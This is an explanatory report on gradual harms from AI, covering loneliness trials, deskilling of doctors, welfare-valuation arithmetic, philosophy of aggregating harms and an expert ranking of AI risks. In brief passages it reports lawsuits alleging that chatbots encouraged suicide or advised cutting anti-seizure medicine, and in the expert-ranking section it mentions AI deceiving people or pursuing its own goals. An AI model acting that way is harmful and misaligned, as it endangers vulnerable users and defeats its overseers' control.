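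Rich people can spend money to change laws. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with government decisions on 1,779 American policy questions. They found that the views of affluent people strongly predicted what the government did, while those of average citizens had almost no independent effect. Other researchers reanalyzed the same data and found that the two groups agreed on about nine in ten questions. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time. "Affluent" meant roughly the richest tenth, so both results are weak evidence about the influence of a few AI billionaires.

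In 2025, AI investors and executives put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation. But Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that wants stricter rules. Nobody has shown how much either group has changed the law.

Losing a job, or failing to get a first one, can do lasting damage. Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first than they otherwise would have, and took around ten years to catch up. If AI has the same effect on young people, the harm could be large even if total employment never falls. But recessions end and employers start hiring again, whereas it's too early to know if the shortage of entry-level jobs will last much longer than a recession or disappear as young people train for other work.

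A company that could replace its translators with AI can offer them less, even if it never replaces any. If this happened to most workers at once, they would lose much of their bargaining power, a loss that worries people who write about gradual disempowerment. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services because, as Irwin and Brown quote him, "tighter job markets give workers options".

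American pay shows little sign of lost bargaining power so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure to AI and young recruits' starting salaries. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Their data leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up the most pay in highly exposed jobs. Employers may also be slow to adjust salaries.

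## Is AI lowering people's quality of life?

There is little evidence so far that AI has made people less happy or less satisfied with their lives on average. But in one trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, and a study of Polish doctors suggests that relying on AI may erode skills that patients depend on. AI has also improved cancer screening and some kinds of teaching. The chatbot trials lasted six weeks at most, so they could easily have missed slower effects.

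### How researchers measure it

Researchers mostly use five kinds of measure, and each can miss something important:

| Measure | How researchers get it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | People rate their lives, often from 0 to 10 | Losses they have got used to or don't know about |
| Daily mood | People report how they feel, often by phone | Whether life seems worthwhile: caring for a newborn can be both miserable and important |
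| Loneliness | People say how often they feel left out or lack company | How much company they actually have |
| Health | Diagnoses, symptom questionnaires, deaths | Mild unhappiness, and illnesses that take years to appear |
| Use of time | Diaries or phone records | Whether people enjoyed what they did |

A man who swaps his weekly card game for evenings with a chatbot might report a better mood, the same life satisfaction and less time with friends. Whether his life has got worse depends partly on which of these matters most. Life satisfaction is the easiest of the three to compare across harms, and it is the basis of the WELLBY, which equals one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

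### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

MIT and OpenAI ran one of the first large trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice), which made nine groups. They tracked loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

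The first version of the paper reported small differences between the groups. For example, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same length of time. In a later version, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects from the assigned conditions. In both versions, choosing to use the chatbot more was correlated with ending up worse off on all four measures.

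The correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because the trial didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. Suppose a man breaks his leg in the second week. He sees less of his friends, feels lonelier and talks to the chatbot more, so the chatbot looks harmful even if it cheers him up. Adjusting for how lonely he was at the start doesn't help, because he broke his leg later. Every group also had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one.

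Later trials had more informative comparisons. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. After three weeks, the two groups' social health did not differ significantly overall.

In Li, Folk and colleagues' *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), for two weeks 296 new university students texted a supportive chatbot, texted another first-year student or wrote a short journal entry. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative after the chatbot than after journaling, but only those who texted a person were less lonely two weeks later. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) questions this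 comparison because the human pairs had briefly met face to face and it's unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

A chatbot can relieve loneliness for a few hours without curing it. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after every daily session, but this does not show that they would be less lonely after a month.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether friendlier chatbots affect people's emotional or social health. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to befriend people, and 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on either, but people grew more attached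 to them. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to four points. Across all versions, 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which looks like an early sign of dependence.

### Two weeks without AI

Most people use AI for work and information, and seldom for company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested whether this use affects people's social lives. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services.

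Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. People in this group also saw others in person more often. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. Their working hours, mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

This is the best evidence that everyday AI use makes people lonelier, but the effect is small and could be partly an artefact. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn far more. If the most sociable people in the one-day group were the most likely to leave, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would seem more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar results,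 but no adjustment can fully make up for missing answers. Participants also knew what they had given up, so those who expected a break from AI to help may have reported less loneliness for that reason.

Longer studies have so far been only observational. 404 Media describes one that surveyed more than 2,000 people over a year. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, lonely people went on to use chatbots more, and heavier users went on to feel lonelier. With a broader measure of social connection, only the first link held.

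Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with other people and had slightly lower well-being. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first.

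### Social media as a precedent

Researchers had already used this method on social media. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Leaving freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger trial of about 35,000 people before the 2020 US election, emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram.

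These small averages don't show how evenly the benefit was spread. An average gain of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that 6% of people improved by a full standard deviation, which is a large change, and the rest didn't improve at all.

Trials of this kind may also miss harms that depend on what everyone else does. A teenager who quits Instagram by herself still has friends who arrange their parties there. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks by themselves, but would have paid $28 on average for everyone at their university, including themselves, to give it up. AI could create a similar trap if students who use ChatGPT lose the habit of helping each other, because a student who stops using it might then find it harder to get help from her classmates.

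The dispute over such effects is older than social media. In 1998 the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that people who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When they returned to the same households a few years later, most of the harm had disappeared. Kraut has since co-authored the Character.AI study and the trial of giving up ChatGPT.

Researchers still disagree about whether social media harms mental health. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, blames smartphones and social media for much of the decline in young people's mental health since the early 2010s. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found no reliable effect of social media on mental health. Haidt and his colleague Zach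 Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed studies lasting a day, in which people may have felt withdrawal, with studies lasting weeks. Australia banned under-16s from major platforms in December 2025, while researchers still disagreed. Research on chatbots is only a few years old, so governments may have to decide what to do about them with similarly incomplete evidence.

### Users in severe distress

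A small average effect could conceal serious harm to a few people. In October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated how many users seemed to be in serious trouble. About 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure of 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning, which Mengesha and colleagues used in their self-harm estimate, comes from the same post, as does another 0.15% for signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates, these shares come to 560,000 people for the first and 1.2 million for each of the others. OpenAI cautions that the estimates are rough and the categories overlap. (Gomez and colleagues include suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, but OpenAI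 counted them separately.)

It is hard to tell how much of this distress ChatGPT caused, even by comparing its users with the general population. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, whereas OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is for a week. If each person's crisis lasted one week, about 1.4 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.03% of adults would be in one at any time. If it lasted eight weeks, the share would be about 0.22%. OpenAI's figure lies between the two, so it could be well above or somewhat below the normal rate. It also leaves out anyone who never mentioned a plan to ChatGPT.

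Even a good comparison wouldn't show what caused the difference or rule out harm. A higher rate among users could mean that people in a crisis seek out a chatbot when nobody else is awake. A normal rate could still hide some harm. If ChatGPT had caused or worsened 1% of the cases of apparent psychosis or mania in a single week, that would be 5,600 people.

The same problem applies to deaths. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had the same rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that risk by 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year. That is far more than the few dozen fatal accidents in the incident databases, but researchers currently have no data that would let them detect an effect of that size.

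### The lawsuits

Families have accused AI companies of causing relatives' deaths. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that a Canadian mother sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another case, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

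The October suits are at an early stage, and all of these claims are still allegations. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families, including the family of the 14-year-old boy whose death is in Jiao and colleagues' collection of incidents. Because they settled, no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

A verdict would be evidence about one person's case, but not about the overall effect of chatbots. A court could rightly find that a chatbot contributed to a death even if chatbots prevented more suicides than they caused. The company could still be at fault, just as a hospital that saves many lives can be liable for a careless mistake.

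### Workers' well-being

In the longest study of AI and workers' well-being, Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) found no sign that exposure to AI had harmed life satisfaction, job satisfaction or mental health. They used a German survey that had followed the same people for years, and compared workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI between 2000 and 2020. Workers' physical health improved slightly, particularly among people without a degree, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding.

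The researchers found small falls in life and job satisfaction when they used workers' own reports of how much they dealt with AI. People who dislike their jobs may notice new technology more, or the occupational measure may be too crude to detect a real effect. The data end two years before ChatGPT appeared. Germany has strong unions and job protection, so workers elsewhere might have fared worse.

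Research on newer AI gives mixed results. In the study that found AI made customer-support agents more productive, customers also became politer and asked for a manager less often. Noy and Zhang's professionals reported more job satisfaction when they wrote with ChatGPT. But in experiments with 3,562 people by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025), those who did one task with AI and then a different task alone felt less motivated and more bored during the second task than people who did both alone. These experiments lasted about an hour, and boredom on a made-up task may not resemble boredom in a job.

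Giving up AI may also make people feel more capable. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the group that gave up AI for two weeks later reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, by about 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference was significant when the two weeks ended, so the result needs repeating.

### Loss of skill

When people actually become less competent, rather than just feeling that way, they can injure others. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called adenomas that can turn into bowel cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The clinics used it for only some patients, so the researchers could check how well the doctors did without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than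 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

After doctors began using AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas without it fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is that they had come to rely on the software to point out adenomas and searched less carefully when it was off.

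There are several reasons to doubt that using AI made the doctors less skilled. Nobody assigned patients to AI at random, so those examined without it may have had fewer adenomas to find. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Detection with AI was also lower than it had been before the clinics introduced it, which suggests that something else changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

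If the effect is real, this slow harm could lead to physical injury. Douglas Corley and colleagues (2014) found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate went with a 3% lower risk that a patient would later develop bowel cancer that the colonoscopy hadn't caught. At that rate, a six-point drop would raise the risk by about 20% (0.97⁻⁶ ≈ 1.20). In their data, such cancers followed roughly 23 in 10,000 colonoscopies, so a 20% increase would mean four or five more per 10,000. Each patient would fall ill years later, after an examination in which the AI was switched off, so probably nobody would record the case as an AI incident.

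### Gains in health, learning and support

The same software also helps doctors find more growths. Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) combined 44 randomised trials and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If a clinic gains eight percentage points when the AI is on and loses six when it is off, it will find more adenomas overall as long as it uses AI for more than 6 ÷ (8 + 6) ≈ 43% of patients. This assumes that any loss of skill doesn't also reduce the benefit of the AI, and the Polish figures are some reason to doubt that.

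Breast screening provides stronger evidence of a benefit. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found 29% more cancers than the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan, and required 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused symptoms. But if finding them saves lives, even a small improvement in screening could outweigh many weeks of slightly greater loneliness.

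In education, the effect depends heavily on how the AI works. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students an ordinary chatbot, an AI tutor that offered hints without giving away answers, or only their usual books and notes. Both kinds of AI improved students' practice work in maths. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while students who had used the tutor largely avoided this loss. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a well-taught class, and in less time.

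Some mental health chatbots also seem to help. Users in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reported better sleep and higher life satisfaction after four weeks. But many people seek help when they feel at their worst, and would have improved somewhat anyway. Randomised trials avoid this problem. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial with American college students, a well-being app increased positive feelings but didn't reduce negative ones. In a trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, symptoms improved more among people who used a therapy chatbot than among those on a waiting list.

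For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a waiting list for therapy, though that is a low standard to compare it with. A chatbot can help someone who has no friend or therapist to talk to, even if it is worse company than a friend or worse at therapy than a therapist. It can also harm people who stop contacting the friends and therapist they already have.

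## How can slow harms and accidents be put on one scale?

Economists compare a slightly worse year for millions of people with a death on the road by converting both into total well-being or money. At official British values, a fall in life satisfaction too small for an ordinary survey to detect would be as bad as about 3,000 deaths. The other main method is to ask experts to rate every kind of harm on a single scale of severity. In a study published in 2026, experts gave concentration of power and AI-enabled weapons almost the same score. Both results depend heavily on how people weigh one kind of harm against another, and some philosophers think it is wrong to add up tiny losses until they outweigh a death.

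### The price of a point and the price of a death

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, so a man whose rating falls from 7 to 6 out of 10 for three years loses three WELLBYs. *Measuring life satisfaction*, from the British housing charity HACT, gives the UK Treasury's recommended value of £13,000 per WELLBY, with low and high estimates of £10,000 and £16,000.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* bases the high estimate on research into what people would pay for greater life satisfaction, and the low estimate on the value of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. In Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), a minister gives that value as £70,000. Dividing this by seven gives £10,000 per point of life satisfaction, assuming a year in full health is worth seven points more than being dead.

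These WELLBY values date from 2021 and still seem to be in force. In June 2026, an MP asked the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the wellbeing guidance. She pointed to the 2021 document and to a new edition of the Green Book, the government's manual for judging spending plans, but announced no new figure (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026, transcript).

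The value of a prevented fatality is the sum a government is willing to spend to avoid one expected death. Economists also call it the value of a statistical life (OECD, *Evaluating the economic benefits of environmental policies that save lives*, 2025). Neither name fits well, because the sum isn't the price of any particular person. Suppose a safer road junction would cut each of 100,000 people's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, and each of them would pay £20 for that. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

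Britain's Department for Transport valued preventing one road death at £1.14 million in 2000 prices, according to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. The department raises the figure as national income per head grows, and by 2019 it was about £2 million. But *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the transport research company TRL, reports that the method for estimating what people would pay for safety hasn't changed since 1997, and the method for lost output hasn't changed since 1993. The 1997 research relied on interviews with only 167 people.

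### A worked comparison

Suppose AI lowers the life satisfaction of 50 million adults, about nine-tenths of those in the UK, by 0.01 points for one year.

50,000,000 × 0.01 = 500,000 WELLBYs

500,000 × £13,000 = £6.5 billion

£6.5 billion ÷ £2 million = 3,250 deaths

That is about twice the number of people who die on Britain's roads in a year. The answer would be 2,500 with the low value of a WELLBY and 4,000 with the high value.

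Both prices date from around 2019. A rough adjustment for inflation and income growth up to 2025 raises them to about £16,500 and £2.6 million. The total loss rises to about £8.3 billion but still equals about 3,200 deaths, because both prices have risen by a similar proportion. An analyst who updated only the value of a prevented fatality would wrongly get 2,500 deaths.

The choice of country matters more. The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented fatality at $13.7 million in 2024, more than four times the British figure. Dividing £8.3 billion by the American value gives fewer than 800 deaths. But Americans are richer and would probably pay more for a point of life satisfaction too, so it is hard to justify combining the British value of a WELLBY with the American value of a death.

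Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Equity, transferability and global application* (2026) describes "value transfer", which means taking an estimate from one place and applying it, with judgement, to another. The foundation, a safety charity, has built a bank of such values that includes deaths avoided and well-being gained. If analysts adjusted both for local incomes, the same harm would count for less in Kenya than in Britain. Many people would object to that, even if the adjusted values correctly described what people in each country could pay. Any attempt to price a chatbot's effects worldwide would face this problem.

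At these prices, a very small slow harm would outweigh the accidents so far. If AI accidents killed 50 people in a year, which is probably more than the incident databases recorded in any year before 2025, the loss would be £100 million, or about 7,700 WELLBYs. An average fall of 0.00015 points among 50 million adults would be an equal loss. So whether slow harms already add up to more than accidents depends on whether AI makes people very slightly less satisfied on average or slightly more.

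### Why another method gives 1,800 deaths

The comparison also works without money. Suppose each person who dies loses 40 years at 7 points of life satisfaction, which is 280 WELLBYs. Then 500,000 WELLBYs equal about 1,800 deaths, a little over half the earlier estimate.

The two answers differ because the official prices imply a smaller loss from each death. At £13,000 per WELLBY, £2 million is worth about 154 WELLBYs, or 22 years of life at 7 points. Someone who dies on the road at 40 would usually have lived for much more than another 22 years.

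Part of the gap comes from giving distant years the same weight as this one. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* explains discounting, the usual government practice of giving future benefits less weight. At 1.5% a year, a rate the Treasury has used for life and health, 40 years of equal yearly benefits count as about 30.

Another part comes from assuming that death is equivalent to a rating of 0. People who rate their lives at 1 or 2 may differ on whether their lives are worth living. Small surveys suggest that people consider life no better than death at a rating of about 2. If so, someone at 7 loses five points, rather than seven, for each year of life lost.

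| How to count a death | WELLBYs lost per death | Deaths equal to 500,000 WELLBYs |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million, at £13,000 per WELLBY | 154 | 3,250 |
| 40 years at 7 points | 280 | 1,800 |
| The same, discounted at 1.5% | 209 | 2,400 |
| 40 years, with death equivalent to a rating of 2 | 200 | 2,500 |
| Discounted, with death equivalent to 2 | 150 | 3,300 |

The last row almost matches the first, largely by coincidence. The £2 million comes from what people said they would pay for safer travel, and nobody set it with life satisfaction in mind. People are bad at thinking about a risk of 1 in 100,000, so their answers could easily have been twice or half as high.

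Government departments have the same difficulty even when comparing only risks to life and health. Nielsen and Chilton, in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, identify three competing ways of pricing a longer life: per death prevented, per year of life, and per year in full health. They propose using gains in life expectancy as a common unit, so that departments could make consistent decisions while keeping their own methods of collecting data. This would help people compare road safety with medicine, but someone would still have to decide how much loss of life expectancy is as bad as a lonelier year.

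### A loss too small to detect

Nobody would notice if their life satisfaction fell by 0.01 points, and a survey probably wouldn't detect it either. Suppose researchers survey one random group of adults before an AI product arrives and another group a year later. The rule of thumb for trust surveys also works here, with the square of the standard deviation of life satisfaction in place of p × (1 − p). If the standard deviation is 1.8 points, an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.01 points requires

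15.68 × 1.8² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 508,000 people per survey.

The 15.68 is the unrounded form of the 16 in that rule. Britain's statistics office asked roughly 150,000 people about well-being each year in the 2010s. With surveys of that size, the smallest change researchers could reliably detect would be about 0.018 points. To detect the 0.00015-point change that would match 50 deaths, they would need more than two billion people in each survey.

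Surveying even half a million people wouldn't tell researchers what caused the change. They would have to remove, very precisely, the effects of illness, prices, politics and everything else that changed in the same year. Average life satisfaction in the UK fell by about 0.27 points in the first year of the pandemic, 27 times the loss in the example.

An experiment would establish the cause, but most are far too small. The trial in which about 600 people gave up AI assistants found no significant change in their broader well-being. With two groups of 312 people, researchers could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.4 points, or perhaps 0.3 if they also used each person's rating from before the trial. A loss of 0.4 points across 50 million adults would cost £260 billion a year, so finding no significant effect in a trial of this size rules out very few of the losses that would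 matter to a government.

The calculation should also include what people gain from AI. On average, Americans said they would want about $98 to give up generative AI for a month. That is about £900 over a year, or 0.07 WELLBYs at the Treasury's value. This gain is seven times the loss in the example. But the amount people ask for may be a poor guide to their well-being. Facebook users typically wanted about $100 to leave the site for four weeks, and those who left became slightly happier.

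### Should anyone add up small losses?

The arithmetic so far assumes that a loss of 0.01 points for each of 100 people is as bad as a loss of one point for one person. The Treasury's recommended conversion includes this assumption because it is linear. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether enough tiny losses can be worse than a death.

Derek Parfit gave a reason to take tiny harms seriously in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim strapped to a machine. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end the victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers still acted wrongly,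 because of what they did together.

Parfit's example undermines the excuse that a company's contribution to a slow harm is too small to matter. If ten apps each make a teenager slightly lonelier, all ten companies may share responsibility for a serious harm. But the example doesn't show that losing 500,000 WELLBYs is as bad as thousands of deaths, because each of Parfit's victims ends up in terrible pain, while each of the 50 million adults ends up almost exactly as satisfied as before.

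Alastair Norcross defended adding across people in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He argued that there is some number of mild headaches that it would be better to prevent than one death. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For any harm to one person, a slightly less serious harm is worse if enough people suffer it. One death, for example, is less bad than many people becoming paralysed.
2. Repeating this step leads from death, through less and less serious injuries, down to headaches.
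3. If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.
4. So enough headaches are worse than one death.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. Some philosophers reject step 3. Others think that at some point in the series, no number of the next-worst injury could outweigh the one before it, though it's hard to say why, since the two are nearly the same.

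Norcross also pointed out that people already trade lives for convenience. A lower national speed limit would save lives but make millions of journeys slightly longer, and few people think governments are obliged to impose one. Transport officials make such trades explicit by putting a price on both travel time and deaths.

T. M. Scanlon's example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) supports the opposite conclusion. Jones, a technician, is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him now, his colleagues would have to stop the broadcast for 15 minutes. If they wait an hour until the match ends, his injury won't get worse, but he will be in agony the whole time. Scanlon thought they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

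If people simply add up the losses, a few dozen viewers are enough to reverse that decision. Suppose Jones's agony lowers his mood by ten points for an hour, and the interruption lowers each viewer's mood by one point for a quarter of an hour. Forty viewers would together lose as much as Jones, so with a billion viewers the rescue would look like an enormous mistake.

Scanlon avoided this by asking whether people could justify a rule to each person it affects individually. Jones has a much stronger complaint about the wait than any viewer has about missing part of a match, and the viewers' complaints can't be added together, even if there are a billion of them. This seems right about Jones, but it makes it hard to explain why anyone should save five people rather than one. Scanlon allowed the number of people affected to settle the choice between harms of similar seriousness.

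In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes a compromise in which we add up claims for help, but only those that are serious enough compared with the strongest opposing claim. He decides which claims qualify by asking what one person could reasonably refuse to give up for another. A woman could not reasonably let a stranger die to spare herself a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. She might reasonably refuse to give up the use of her legs to save him, so enough cases of paralysis could outweigh his death.

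On this view, the distribution of a slow harm matters as much as its total. All of these losses come to 500,000 WELLBYs:

| Who loses, for one year | Result of adding | Voorhoeve's view |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million people lose 0.01 points each | 3,250 deaths | No claim competes with a life |
| 500,000 people lose 1 point each | 3,250 deaths | Probably none does |
| 100,000 people lose 5 points each | 3,250 deaths | Some may well compete |

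A survey average could fall by 0.01 points mostly because a small group has become severely depressed, or because everyone is very slightly more bored, and the average alone doesn't show which. The depression might be urgent both on Voorhoeve's view and when harms are simply added up, but the boredom would be urgent only when they are added up.

In 1990 the US state of Oregon ranked medical treatments by benefit relative to cost, to decide which ones to pay for. Its first list put dental caps above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. After an outcry, the state abandoned that method. Poor data may explain the ranking, but many people objected to the idea that small benefits like capped teeth could add up without limit and outweigh a life.

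The case for adding the two harms together is stronger when the same people bear both and nobody knows who will die. Spread across 50 million adults, 3,250 deaths are a risk of about 1 in 15,400 for each. At the official prices, avoiding that risk is worth £130 to each adult, the same as avoiding a loss of 0.01 points of life satisfaction. An adult who thought about it might be indifferent between the two, and policymakers who respected that judgement wouldn't be sacrificing some people for others.

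This argument is much weaker when the people who bear the risks are not the ones who benefit. Pedestrians may face most of the danger from a new driving system while its passengers enjoy the convenience, and a chatbot that mildly helps most users may endanger a few who are already in crisis. Those at risk could fairly object that nobody asked them to accept that risk for other people's benefit.

### Asking 272 experts

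The second method uses expert judgment and doesn't require a price for each harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 AI risk experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

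The experts judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was. They did this twice, first assuming "business as usual", with no extra measures against AI risks, and then assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

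MIT FutureTech, the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that led the study, published the scale. It covers ten kinds of harm, and three of them show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
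| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The researchers then calculated a mean severity for each risk. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic. The levels are numbered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Multiplying each level's number by its share of the points and adding the results gives a mean of 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

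### A near-tie at the top

Five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
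| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities of AI systems, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, that could cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

The order within this group means very little. If every expert moved five of their 100 points from "severe" to "substantial", the mean would fall by 0.05, which is the gap between first place and fifth. Each expert also rated only the subjects they knew about, so different groups judged different risks. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralisation and 71 in false information. A slightly more pessimistic group could easily have changed the order.

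Of the 24 categories, the closest to accidents is lack of capability or robustness, which covers AI systems that don't perform reliably as conditions change. It wasn't among the five most severe risks, and its chance of catastrophe with mitigations was between 5% and 10%. The experts therefore ranked the centralisation of power and false information above ordinary system failures, which gives some support to the view that slow harms matter more.

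But the ranking compares kinds of cause more than speeds of harm, so its categories don't separate slow harms from accidents cleanly. An AI that causes a disaster by pursuing its own goals would be an accident under a broad definition, and the study put it under misalignment or dangerous capabilities. A coup can also concentrate power overnight, and a false answer about medicine can kill someone the same day.

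Mitigations reduced the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The last three mostly build up gradually. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are well placed to capture its benefits. Another expert made a similar point about inequality.

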